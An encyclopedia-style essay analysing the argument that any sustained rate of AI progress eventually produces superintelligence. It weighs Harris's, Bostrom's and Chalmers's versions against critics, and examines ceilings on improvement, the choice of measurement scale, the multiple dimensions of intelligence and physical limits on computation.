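# The argument that any sustained rate of AI progress eventually yields superhuman systems

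## What the argument says and who has made it

The "any progress" argument is the claim that if artificial intelligence (AI) keeps improving, however slowly, and is never permanently interrupted, machines will eventually far exceed human intelligence. People who make the argument take no position on when this will happen. They use it mostly against the reply that superhuman AI is too far off to worry about, because they say a slow pace only delays its arrival.

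The best-known statement of the argument is *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, a talk that the American neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris gave at the TEDSummit conference in June 2016. TED's page for the talk showed about 6.2 million views by May 2024. Harris asks his audience to picture two doors. Behind the first, people permanently stop making progress in building intelligent machines. Because intelligence and automation are so valuable, he can think of little that would cause this except a nuclear war, a global pandemic or an asteroid impact. The halt would have to last generation after generation, so he calls it almost by definition the worst thing ever to happen in human history. Behind the second door, people keep improving their machines year after year until they eventually build machines smarter than themselves.

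Harris's two doors cover every case, since progress either stops or continues. But he also assumes that only a catastrophe for civilization would stop it, and that continued progress would eventually produce superhuman machines. Progress could stop while civilization is healthy, because people choose to stop or can't solve the remaining problems. It could also continue forever in steps so small that machines never reach the human level.

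Harris says that anyone who doubts that superintelligent AI is coming has to reject at least one of three assumptions: that intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems, that people will continue to improve their intelligent machines, and that humans are not at or near the peak of intelligence.

He supports the claim about information processing by pointing to the brain, which is made of atoms and produces general intelligence, the ability to think flexibly across many domains. He concludes that matter can produce general intelligence, and that engineers who keep building systems that behave more and more intelligently will produce it too, "unless we are interrupted". The argument takes its name from his next claim, that the rate of progress doesn't matter "because any progress is enough to get us ..." (the scoring area of an American football field). He says explicitly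 that the argument needs neither exponential growth nor Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

His case for continued improvement rests on demand. People want to cure Alzheimer's disease and cancer and to better understand economies and the climate, so "we will do this, if we can". The condition "if we can" is important, because demand explains why people will try but is not evidence that they will succeed.

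Harris places the mathematician John von Neumann at the top of the human range of intelligence, his own audience somewhat lower and a chicken lower still, and thinks it overwhelmingly likely that intelligence extends much further up than anyone now conceives. He also argues from speed alone. Electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine no smarter than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT would get through 20,000 years of human-level work in a week. The arithmetic is right (a million weeks is about 19,200 years), but the conclusion holds only if thought speeds up in step with the circuits. A critic on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities objected in *It's not Intelligence* that office computers have become enormously faster over twenty years and people still wait for them. The comparison is weak because the programs grew along with the processors,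 but the worry behind it is sounder, since a researcher who has to wait for an experiment gains little from thinking faster.

### Earlier and parallel versions

Harris had made the point more briefly the year before in *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, an essay for the online magazine Edge, where he wrote, "We need only continue to produce better computers". In the same month as the TED talk, Elon Musk told a conference in California that on "any rate of advancement in AI" people would be "left behind by a lot", according to *Tech billionaire believes robots will reduce us*, an article on the Irish news site The Journal.

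Musk has made the same kind of argument about video games. In remarks quoted by the bioethics site BioEdge, he says that any rate of improvement will eventually make games indistinguishable from reality, even if the rate falls a thousandfold, because one can always imagine the world 10,000 years from now. He concludes that people almost certainly live in a simulation. The form of the argument has little to do with AI. It fits anything that improves towards a threshold, including the speed of sprinters, yet nobody expects sprinters to outrun a cheetah. Any support for the AI version must therefore come from facts about intelligence and AI research.

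The idea is much older than computers. In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, wrote a letter to a Christchurch newspaper under the title *Darwin Among the Machines*. He wrote that it was "simply a question of time" before machines held supremacy over the world, because machinery had advanced rapidly while animals and plants changed slowly. The argument depends on this difference, since improving machines will overtake humans only if humans improve more slowly or not at all. Later writers mostly leave this condition unstated.

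### Superhuman systems and superintelligence

A superhuman system beats the best humans at a stated task or set of tasks. It may be very narrow. The chess program Stockfish, running on an ordinary laptop, beats every living grandmaster but can only play chess. Harris writes in the Edge essay that the computer he is typing on already has superhuman powers of memory and calculation. Computers had such powers long before they could hold a conversation.

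Superintelligence is a much stronger notion, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) describes a system "far more effective than a human brain in practically all intellectual endeavors", including strategy, science and invention. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) suggests a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The threshold is the level at which a system counts as superintelligent, and these two definitions may set it at different levels.

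Stockfish is superhuman at chess without being superintelligent. People who make the "any progress" argument often go from predicting superhuman performance at some tasks to predicting superintelligence, citing the growing number of tasks at which machines beat humans. But a list of such tasks can grow every year without ever covering nearly all intellectual work. The dispute is about superintelligence, since machines are already superhuman at some tasks.

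### Bostrom's conjecture

Bostrom's paper states the general idea more carefully and doesn't limit it to AI. He calls it the Technological Completion Conjecture. According to this conjecture, if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". To conclude that people will eventually obtain superintelligence, one has to add that it is such a capability, meaning that some physically possible technology would provide it.

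Bostrom compares technological development to pouring sand into a large but finite box. The box represents all the capabilities that technology could ever provide, and the sand represents research effort. Where one pours the sand determines where it piles up first, but the whole box eventually fills if the pouring continues. Funders who neglect a field therefore only delay it, because general advances in instruments and understanding eventually make the neglected problem so easy that a tiny effort solves it.

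He says the conjecture could be false and gives two ways this might happen. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, even with indefinitely long effort. Or some capability might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though research in general continues.

Bostrom also replies to the objection that progress could become extremely difficult. If the difficulty is only a large number of hard but feasible steps, it would delay the result without preventing it. A permanent barrier would have to be of another kind, such as a system so complex and so intolerant of error that engineers could neither develop it by trial and error nor test its parts separately. Bostrom adds that such barriers would have to block every route, including biotechnology and nanotechnology as well as AI, and he thinks this is unlikely. However, he is discussing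 any radical change in the human condition. His reply is weaker for a claim about machine superintelligence alone, since a barrier to AI would be enough to prevent it.

Bostrom's condition also differs from Harris's. Harris assumes that improvement continues, while Bostrom assumes only that effort continues and conjectures that the results will follow. Bostrom's claim is bolder and probably more useful, because an observer can check whether people are still trying, whereas much of the dispute between the two sides is about whether improvement will continue.

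### Chalmers's argument in steps

Chalmers breaks the route into stages. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence in the sense of the mouse comparison. He argues that there will be AI before long; that if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after; and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument does set time limits, though they are long by the standards of the field.

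Every step of Chalmers's argument carries the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems: a disaster, a lack of resources, a lack of desire, or active prevention. Chalmers does not count everything that would prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because that would make his conclusion nearly trivial. Harris's "unless we are interrupted" would likewise be trivially true if every way of falling short counted as an interruption. Chalmers concedes that his distinction blurs in places, since a shortage of resources can be treated either as a circumstance that blocks a capacity or as a sign that the capacity was never there.

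He gives two main reasons to expect human-level AI. First, the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who have foresight should be able to do it faster. The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build AI. If they use a method they can extend, such as machine learning, then a better learning algorithm or more training should produce something smarter. But making a brain simulation more exact would not make it more intelligent than the brain it copies.

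The step to superintelligence assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis. He considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising place to attack it.

Chalmers sorts the ways the argument might fail into three classes. Structural obstacles are facts about intelligence itself. Humans might already be near the upper limit, or might be unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or each gain in intelligence might lead to a smaller one (diminishing returns, which Chalmers thinks is the most serious of these obstacles). A correlation obstacle would arise if the self-improving ability, say programming, grew without improving the abilities people care about, such as solving scientific problems or waging war. Manifestation obstacles are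 the defeaters, which prevent anyone from using the capacity even though it exists.

Chalmers finds no conclusive argument against any of these obstacles. He thinks the most likely ones are motivational, because people, or the machines themselves, may not want to take the next step. Harris disagrees. He sees no way for people to halt the progress already under way, and can imagine only a catastrophe stopping it.

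### Without acceleration or self-improvement

The intelligence explosion is a more famous idea that often accompanies the "any progress" argument. The British statistician I. J. Good described it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, and human intelligence would soon be "left far behind". Alan Turing had said something similar in 1951, that once machine thinking had started, it "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). Both claims concern what happens after machines reach a certain level, and how fast.

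The other idea is exponential growth. Bostrom reviews the forecasts of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who plots progress in computing, communications and biotechnology and finds that performance doubles every couple of years. Kurzweil extends the curves to a "singularity" around 2045. Bostrom doubts that the trends must continue and points out that Kurzweil picked fast-moving fields. The world economy, which reflects useful innovation of all kinds, doubles about every twenty years.

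None of this affects the "any progress" argument. If the doubling time is twenty years instead of two, or if growth is linear, the argument still leads to superhuman machines, but later. If machines never help design their successors, human engineers have to do all the work. Harris brings in Good's explosion as a danger that follows once machines are smarter than people, but his argument that they will become smarter doesn't depend on it. Chalmers does rely on Good for his last step. The two arguments are easy to confuse, and the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) conflates them in its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, which quotes Good and then begins explaining his argument by remarking that computers surpass human abilities in new ways every year.

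The argument's great attraction is that it needs no mechanism or growth curve. Bostrom notes that the forecast date of the singularity had receded by roughly a year per year. Good expected it before 2000, the novelist Vernor Vinge before 2023 and Kurzweil by 2045. The argument can't fail in that way because it names no date, but this also means that no disappointing decade counts against it, so it can be tested only through its premises.

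### The premises laid out

Davey (2016), in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, reports Harris as saying that his three assumptions are all one needs to accept in order to see that superintelligent AI is inevitable. They are not quite enough. A version in which the conclusion does follow looks something like this:

1. Intelligence is information processing in physical systems, so machines can have it.
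2. Physical law permits intelligence far above that of the best humans.
3. People continue to improve their machines at some rate above zero.
4. The improvement lies along the relevant dimension: it brings machines closer to superintelligence, and not merely to being faster, cheaper or better at chess.
5. The improvement has no ceiling below the threshold, a ceiling being a level that a path of improvement approaches but never passes.
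6. Nothing interrupts the improvement for good.
7. Enough time is available for the improvement to reach the threshold.
8. Therefore machines will at some time be superintelligent.

Harris argues for the first three. He mentions interruption in passing, and leaves the premises about dimension, ceiling and time unspoken.

Physics and the theory of computation are relevant to whether machines can be intelligent and how far they could surpass humans. Chalmers grants that physical law may well limit intelligence, but he sees little reason to think human thought is close to the limit, since it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached it. This is probably the least contested part of the argument.

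The critic at Conscious Entities attacks the premise about dimension by asking "better at what?". The critic distinguishes computation, inventiveness and agency, and denies that a machine could be a million times more of an agent than a person. The post's remarks on what machines could not yet do date from around the time of Harris's talk and are now out of date, but the question is fair. Butler's letter unintentionally illustrates the problem. He admires the watch as the descendant of the cumbersome clocks of the thirteenth century, but six centuries of improvement had brought clockwork no closer to thought. Chalmers answers that the abilities people care about need not themselves grow with design skill, as long as better designers can build systems that have those abilities. The relevant evidence comes from measurements of AI systems, particularly of whether gains on tests carry over to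 untested work.

Three kinds of evidence bear on whether AI progress has a ceiling. Mathematics shows which patterns of improvement have one, since gains can continue forever and still add up to a finite amount. The economics of research indicates which pattern AI is likely to follow, by showing how much more effort each further gain takes. Physics limits how far any pattern of improvement can go. Evidence on whether progress could stop permanently comes from the history of abandoned technologies and from estimates of the chance of a catastrophe from which civilization doesn't recover, though Harris considers only catastrophe as a possible cause.

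The pace of progress matters even though the argument is meant to hold at any pace, because slower progress needs more time. Suppose the threshold is fifty years away at the present rate. At a thousandth of that rate, the slowdown Musk dismisses as unimportant in the case of video games, it is 50,000 years away, about ten times the length of recorded history. The argument then requires that nothing permanently end the work in all that time.

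## The logic: when endless improvement reaches a given level and when it does not

Harris's remark that any progress is enough follows from simple arithmetic if AI systems gain at least some fixed amount of capability every year, however small. The time to close a gap is then at most the size of the gap divided by that minimum yearly gain. If the threshold lies 10 units above today's systems, they reach it in 100 years at 0.1 units a year and in 10,000 years at 0.001 units a year.

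When growth is by a fixed percentage, the gains also never fall below a minimum size, since each is larger than the last. In a January 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten points out that a savings account paying 1% interest grows exponentially without ever making its owner suddenly rich. The example works well against an intelligence explosion, which is what he is disputing. But the same account multiplies a deposit by a hundred in about 463 years, and the argument that progress eventually reaches a given level doesn't require it to happen any faster.

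"Any rate above zero" can also mean something weaker, that systems get at least a little better every year. The yearly gains then need not stay above any fixed positive amount, so they may shrink towards zero. Whether systems ever reach the threshold depends on how fast the gains shrink.

### Gains that shrink

Chalmers gives an example of gains that shrink too fast. A 10% increase in intelligence might yield only a 5% increase in the next generation of machines, then 2.5%, and so on. A system that starts at 100 goes to 110, then 115.5, 118.4, 119.9 and 120.6. It keeps improving forever but never passes about 121.4. If the gains had stayed at 10%, the system would have reached more than a hundred times its starting level after forty-nine steps.

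Shrinking gains can also add up to more than any finite amount. Suppose systems gain one unit at the first step, half a unit at the second, and 1/n of a unit at step n. The third and fourth steps together add more than half a unit, as do the next four steps, the next eight, and every later block twice as long as the one before. The total therefore passes every finite level eventually, but it grows more and more slowly. Systems gain their first 10 units in 12,367 steps and need about 272 million steps to gain 20.

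A small change in the pattern is enough to create a ceiling. If the gain at step n is 1/n^1.01 instead of 1/n, the total never exceeds about 100.6 units. An observer would have trouble noticing the difference, since after a hundred steps the total gain is 5.08 units instead of 5.19.

| Gain at each step | Steps to gain 20 units | Steps to gain 25 units | Ceiling on the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
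| 0.1 units | 200 | 250 | none |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, starting from a level of 100 | 5 | never | about 21.4 units |
| 1/n units | 272 million | 40 billion | none |
| 1/n^1.01 units | 2.4 billion | 1.4 trillion | about 100.6 units |

The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2012), in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers*, objected that a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the one before, will reach a limit. In a later reply to his commentators, Chalmers answered that his argument rules this out by definition. He had defined δ as the difference in intelligence between the first machine to surpass all humans and whoever built it, and had required every later machine to exceed its own builder's intelligence by at least δ. With increases of at least that size, the machines must eventually pass any finite level.

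Chalmers is right about the logic, but the definition doesn't guarantee that real machines will behave this way. Somebody still has to show that each machine in the series could build a successor better by δ. Chalmers accepts that this needs to be shown. He thinks it follows from his proportionality thesis about intelligence and design skill, and he regrets that none of the 26 commentaries concentrated on that thesis.

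### How high the ceiling has to be

In the table, the path that reaches 20 units first is the only one that never reaches 25. So where the ceiling on improvement lies matters more than whether there is one. Systems reach the threshold if the gains over all future steps add up to more than the gap, but not if the total is equal to the gap or smaller.

People who discuss explosive growth often require much more than this. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) works out when AI systems that build their own successors could pass every finite level of capability before some fixed date. The first requirement, which he calls the boundlessness condition, is that the sum of the gains must diverge, meaning that it eventually exceeds any finite number. A gain of 1/n in round n satisfies this condition, but a gain of 1/n^1.01 does not. The second requirement is that each round of improvement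 must take less time than the last, with the times shrinking fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit in before the date.

The "any progress" argument needs neither condition. It sets no date, so each round can take any length of time, and it requires capability to reach only one given level, not every level. If the nth round adds 1/n^1.01 units, the total gain is bounded but still passes a threshold 20 units above the start. Boundlessness would guarantee the conclusion if improvement never stopped, but an argument for superintelligence doesn't need to claim that intelligence can grow forever.

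Chess skill has a ceiling, but it is far above human level. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten explains why no player can have an unlimited Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength. A program that chooses a worse move than it could have 1% of the time makes about one such error every two fifty-move games. In the games without errors, it does as well as a perfect opponent, so it scores at least a quarter of the points overall, which puts it at most about 200 rating points below perfect play. Felten cites research by Ken Regan that puts perfect play at around 3600. Felten estimated the program Stockfish at about 3400 and DeepMind's AlphaZero at perhaps 3500, and expected progress to level off within a few years.

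No human has ever had a chess rating above 2882. Ratings of humans and programs aren't strictly comparable, but programs are rated so far above humans that this doesn't matter. Felten offers the ceiling in chess as a reason to doubt endless growth. He is probably right about chess, but programs surpassed humans despite the ceiling.

Progress can also slow drastically without having a ceiling, which is a level at which the rate of improvement falls to zero. Suppose the rate depends only on the level systems have already reached, changes smoothly from one level to the next, and is above zero at every level up to and including the threshold. Then the lowest rate along the way is also above zero. It serves as the fixed minimum, so systems reach the threshold in finite time. This is the most defensible version of the claim that any rate of progress is enough.

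The guarantee can be worthless in practice. In one of the relationships Ord lists, the rate of improvement is inversely proportional to the 999th power of the level. Capability then grows without limit, but a system that starts at level 1 and at first improves by one unit a year would need about 10^298 years to reach level 2. Felten's model is less extreme. Its growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, so intelligence grows only slightly faster than a straight line. Felten uses this result to argue against Good's intelligence explosion, but someone who accepts the model should still expect machines to pass every finite threshold.

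Ord notes that in standard economic models of research, diminishing returns alone can never bring progress to a halt. He attributes this to the simple formula economists chose, and says that slightly more flexible equations easily produce a ceiling. Anyone who uses the simple formula has assumed there is no ceiling before looking at any data, so the lack of a ceiling in these models is no reason for comfort or alarm.

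The data may not do much to show whether growth has a ceiling either. In logistic growth, the standard model of growth that levels off, a system at 1% of its ceiling still grows at 99% of the rate it would have with no ceiling. Ord makes a similar point that whether an explosion happens depends on how the growth rate behaves at every level, including levels nobody has reached. Measurements over a limited range therefore can't settle the question unless we already know the form of the equation.

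A ceiling may also apply only to one way of building AI. Ord distinguishes the limits of intelligence itself from those of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data, any of which could stop progress earlier. Developers who reach one of these earlier limits could change their method. Chalmers calls this "hill-leaping". A designer at the top of one hill sees higher ground some way off and jumps to it, whereas blind trial and error would remain on the first hill. He also expects so many possible directions of improvement that getting stuck is unlikely. This is a reason for optimism about getting past a particular method's ceiling, but it assumes that designers can identify a better method while still using the old one.

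### The choice of scale

This arithmetic assumes a unit of capability, but no agreed unit exists. Ord points out that even if researchers could rank every AI system from least to most intelligent, it would still be unclear what numbers to give them.

Elo ratings show that the same progress can look linear or exponential, depending on the scale. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64% of the available points in their games. Ord explains that the rating is the logarithm of a more basic number, the player's strength, and that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year, which is linear growth, but this means their strength grew by about a third each year, which is exponential growth. Both scales predict the same results for every game. Felten thinks Elo is the natural scale, because chess federations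 already divide players into classes 200 points wide, but he agrees that changing the scale can turn a straight line into an exponential and back.

Taking logarithms can make steady progress look like slowing progress, but it can't create a ceiling where there was none, as some other changes of scale can. Ord compares the average time a system works between mistakes with the percentage of answers it gets right. If a system errs once in 10 tasks, then once in 100, then once in 1,000, it improves tenfold each time on the first measure. On the second, the same system goes from 90% to 99% to 99.9% and can never pass 100%.

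A claim that AI is improving steadily, or that progress is levelling off, means little without a specified scale. The same history can stay above some positive minimum rate of progress on one scale but not on another. Scores that flatten near 100% on a test may show only that the test cannot measure further improvement. Nor does a straight line on a scale with no upper limit prove that intelligence is unlimited.

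Changing the scale used to measure AI systems doesn't change which systems are better than others. A machine that beats the best humans at nearly all intellectual work does so on any scale, because rescaling moves the threshold along with the machine's score. The choice of scale therefore doesn't affect whether superintelligence ever arrives, only whether its arrival can be inferred from a steady rate of progress. That inference is valid only if, on the same scale, the rate stays above some positive minimum and the threshold is a finite number. For example, on a scale of time between mistakes, a perfect record lies at infinity, so a system could improve steadily forever and never achieve one.

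Chalmers concedes that if his argument succeeds for one measure of intelligence, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, for which it fails. He therefore limits the argument to measures that agree well enough with people's intuitive sense of intelligence. He also proposes a repair, which is to treat δ as a ratio, so that each generation is, say, 1.1 times as intelligent as the last, and to define superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, "100 times, say". Forty-nine generations would then be enough. Chalmers acknowledges that the multiple has to be one that people would recognize as superintelligence.

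The repair relies on multiples, which are meaningful only on a scale with a true zero. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classifies scales by the changes one can make to them without losing information. Its example of a capability score, calculated with a statistical model of test answers, has an arbitrary zero. Suppose two systems score 150 and 300 on such a scale. Subtracting 140 from every score loses no information, but the scores become 10 and 160, so the second system's score goes from twice the first's to sixteen times. "A hundred times human ability" therefore has no fixed meaning on a scale like that.

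One could try to anchor the scale to people. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) compares this to defining temperature by the freezing and boiling points of water, and argues that the same could in principle be done for cognitive abilities. Such anchors set the size of a unit but don't give the scale a true zero, which is why 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Choosing the people is also difficult, since even large international school tests such as PISA underrepresent how much education varies around the world.

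In response to Chalmers, the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure humans devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so the conclusion would still matter. His reply seems right, but it supports the importance of the conclusion more than the arithmetic behind it.

Chalmers has another version that avoids multiples and requires only that some limited number of increases of size δ, perhaps a hundred, be enough for superintelligence. This works better because differences, unlike multiples, make sense on a scale with an arbitrary zero, although one still has to say when two increases are the same size. It is probably safest to define the threshold by what a system can do and not by a score, so that changing the units can't affect whether a machine has crossed it. But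 then one can no longer divide a gap by a rate to calculate when the crossing will happen, or even to show that it will.

### Progress in the wrong direction

A steady gain doesn't help if the scale measures the wrong thing. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this mistake the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his definition of the fallacy as the belief that researchers have been moving along a continuum with AI at its end, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this belief to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

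The comparison combines two different problems. The first is a ceiling, because the tree ends after bringing the monkey only a few tens of metres closer to the Moon, which is 384,000 kilometres away. The second is that a Moon landing also requires rockets, fuel and navigation, which the monkey would still lack even if it could climb forever.

Mitchell's examples of supposed first steps are IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Deep Blue's methods were of little use outside games like chess, while GPT-3's successors did a far wider range of work. Dreyfus's point still holds, because it is about what people can justifiably conclude from an early success. Someone who saw only the early results, and reasoned that each improvement was a step towards general intelligence, would have been as confident about Deep Blue as about GPT-3.

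A single index can hide the fact that one necessary ability isn't improving. Suppose superintelligence needs two abilities, both at level 10, and machines start at level 3 in each. One ability improves by 0.1 a year and the other doesn't improve at all. After 140 years the first is at 17 and the average of the two is 10. An index based on the average would then be at the threshold, even though the second ability was still at level 3.

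Kevin Kelly (2017), in his WIRED essay *The AI Cargo Cult*, goes further and denies that there is a single scale of intelligence. He names Harris among the people whose fears he is answering. He argues that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla. He says that nobody has evidence for such a ranking, and that a squirrel can remember where it left thousands of acorns, which no human could.

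Kelly is right that many pairs of minds have no clear order, but some pairs can still have one. If one system does better than another at every kind of thinking, it is better overall however one weighs them. "Far better than the best humans in nearly all intellectual work" is close to that description, and makes sense without a single scale. Kelly's point does show that this level is harder to reach, because a machine has to improve at many kinds of thinking.

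He answers that engineers can't optimize every dimension at once, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. He gives the example of physical machines, which as a class outdo any human at running, lifting and cutting, although no single machine beats an average human at everything. But the threshold is human performance, and a general machine can do worse than every specialist machine and still beat every human. A phone takes worse pictures than a good modern camera but better ones than most cameras of the 1990s, and it is also a map and a calculator. Trade-offs limit what engineers can get from given resources, but under the "any progress" argument, methods and resources keep improving. Many specialist programs working together could also count as one system.

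Kelly adds that no physical quantity is infinite, so each dimension of intelligence must have a limit, and asks why humans could not already be at the maximum. A finite limit does not defeat the argument, since it can lie well above the threshold. His question is a stronger objection, but computers already play chess better than humans, so humans are not at the maximum for that ability. Whether they are for intelligence in general depends partly on physics.

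Chalmers anticipated the objection about dimensions and restated his argument in terms of two specific capacities instead of "intelligence". A system with more of the first capacity, G, can build systems with proportionately more G again. Programming ability might be an example. The second, H, is something people care about, such as a particular kind of reasoning. He assumes that G "loosely tracks" H, meaning that for any level of H, some level of G is high enough to bring it about. If humans can build systems with more G than they have, and nothing prevents each system from doing what it can, G rises by at least a fixed ratio every generation and H rises as a result.

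The argument still works if H tracks G very weakly, but H takes longer to reach the threshold. Chalmers considers a case in which a hundredfold increase in H takes a thousandfold increase in G. If G grows by 10% per generation, it grows a hundredfold in 49 generations and a thousandfold in 73. The "any progress" argument assumes even less, because it doesn't require machines to design machines. G can be anything that human engineers keep increasing, as long as H rises with it to the threshold.

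This is a good answer to the claim that the argument makes no sense without a single quantity called intelligence, but a much weaker answer to Dreyfus, because it assumes that G tracks H, which he doubted. The critic at Conscious Entities rejects that assumption, arguing that computation, inventiveness and agency are separable, so a machine could have a great deal of one and none of the others. Ord argues more specifically that even unlimited computing efficiency might not produce a system that excels in fields that lack a clean method for grading answers, because much recent training depends on such grading.

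Chalmers calls the extent of the correlations an open question. He expects a measure of intelligence to correlate more strongly with the capacity to calculate than with the capacity for wisdom, and warns that abilities that rise together in humans may not do so in machines. But it would be enough for the correlations to hold in one type of system, if people find it and keep improving it.

### Whether "sustained" makes the argument trivial

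Whether the argument works depends on what "sustained" means. If it means that improvement continues until machines are superintelligent, the argument is true by definition and tells us nothing about AI. If it means only that there is always some improvement, the argument is no longer trivial, but the conclusion doesn't follow, as Chalmers's shrinking percentages show. An intermediate reading is that gains never fall below a fixed minimum on a relevant scale. The conclusion then follows by arithmetic, and the premise is a claim about the future that could be false. This version is the one worth defending, but people who say that "any progress" is enough have usually offered evidence for something much weaker.

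The evidence for continued improvement is typically that AI has improved so far. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case for rapid self-improvement rests on growth assumptions without enough support. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, he finds that Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis suggests only that it holds at some points, when the conclusion requires it to hold throughout. Chalmers had already reduced this requirement somewhat, since he needs growth to continue only for as many generations as it takes to reach the threshold. But those generations are all in the future, and several would be machines unlike any that exist. The argument from slow improvement by human engineers also has to infer future progress from past progress.

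The economist Robin Hanson objected that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because human intelligence is rising too. IQ scores go up by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect), and culture develops as well. Given enough time, Hanson said, these trends would also lead to superintelligence. In his reply to commentators, Chalmers answered that 300 years of the Flynn effect would add only 90 points, well short of the gap between a human and a mouse, whereas he was arguing for superintelligence within centuries.

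Someone who says the rate doesn't matter can't give that reply. If any sustained improvement is enough given unlimited time, rising IQ scores would eventually make unaided humans superintelligent, just as engineering would make machines superintelligent. Most people would refuse to extend the IQ trend that far, presumably because they think brains of roughly the present size and design have a limit. If so, they are judging the trend by what they know about the thing that is improving, and the AI trend should be judged the same way.

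## Evidence from physics and the theory of computation: where the hard limits lie

People expect the rise in IQ scores to stop because brains have limits. Machines also have limits, including exact ones. No signal travels faster than light, and no program can solve certain mathematical problems. But a limit defeats the "any progress" argument only if it stops machines from surpassing human ability.

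### Brains as an existence proof

Human brains prove that human-level intelligence is physically possible, and they run on about 20 watts. They evolved without foresight, which is evidence against the claim that such intelligence is too complicated to arise by trial and error.

Some people deny the further claim that machines can match brains. The physicist Roger Penrose argues from Gödel's theorem that human thought does things no computer program could do. According to the theorem, any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The philosopher John Searle argues that even a faithful computer simulation of a brain might have no mind. Chalmers replies that Penrose still regards the brain as a mechanism that depends on unusual quantum processes, so engineers could in principle build a machine that uses the same processes. He sets Searle's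 objection aside by measuring intelligence wholly by behaviour. A machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. That seems fair, since the definitions of superintelligence in this debate describe how well a system performs.

This leaves the view that something non-physical steers human behaviour and that no machine could reproduce it. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this one. He doesn't consider the question entirely settled.

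The existence of humans shows that human-level intelligence is possible, but not that it is easy to produce. Judging by the oldest undisputed fossils, evolution took at least about 3.5 billion years, and it may also have needed a great deal of luck. Observers can only find themselves on planets where intelligence evolved, so the fact that humans evolved is weak evidence about how likely that was.

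The proof also covers only human-level intelligence. Chalmers doubts that humans are at the upper limit, or even on a local peak with no easy path to anything smarter. The human brain runs on 20 watts in a skull that has to fit through a birth canal, so it would be a strange coincidence if its abilities marked the limit for all possible minds.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind reach a similar view in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They point out that engineers can copy an AI system along with everything it has learned, enlarge its working memory and let many copies share their experience directly. They think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if collectives of AI systems count. This proviso matters because ten thousand copies of a system as good as the best human researcher could do the work of a large institute, even if no single copy surpassed a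 person.

### Energy and heat

The best-known physical limit on computing comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who worked out in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain's 20 watts would therefore be enough for at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

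How much computing the brain does is uncertain. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that somewhere between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations a second would be enough to match its performance, and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would do. A conventional chip erases many bits for each operation. If it erases a thousand, which is only a rough guess, 20 watts would allow 7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, which is 7,000 times Carlsmith's central figure and 70 times the top of his range.

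Simulating the brain in detail would take much more computation. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for brain emulation put a simulation of the electrical behaviour of individual neurons at about 10²² operations a second. On the same guess of a thousand erasures per operation, such a simulation would need at least 29 kilowatts under Landauer's limit. That is far more power than a brain uses, and about as much as a small car engine delivers.

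Existing chips are far from the physical limit on energy efficiency. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip announced in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second on 700 watts. It matches Carlsmith's central estimate for one brain but uses as much power as 35 brains, and each operation takes roughly 240,000 times the Landauer minimum. Heat is therefore unlikely to stop progress before AI becomes superhuman, though these figures don't show that anyone knows what program to run.

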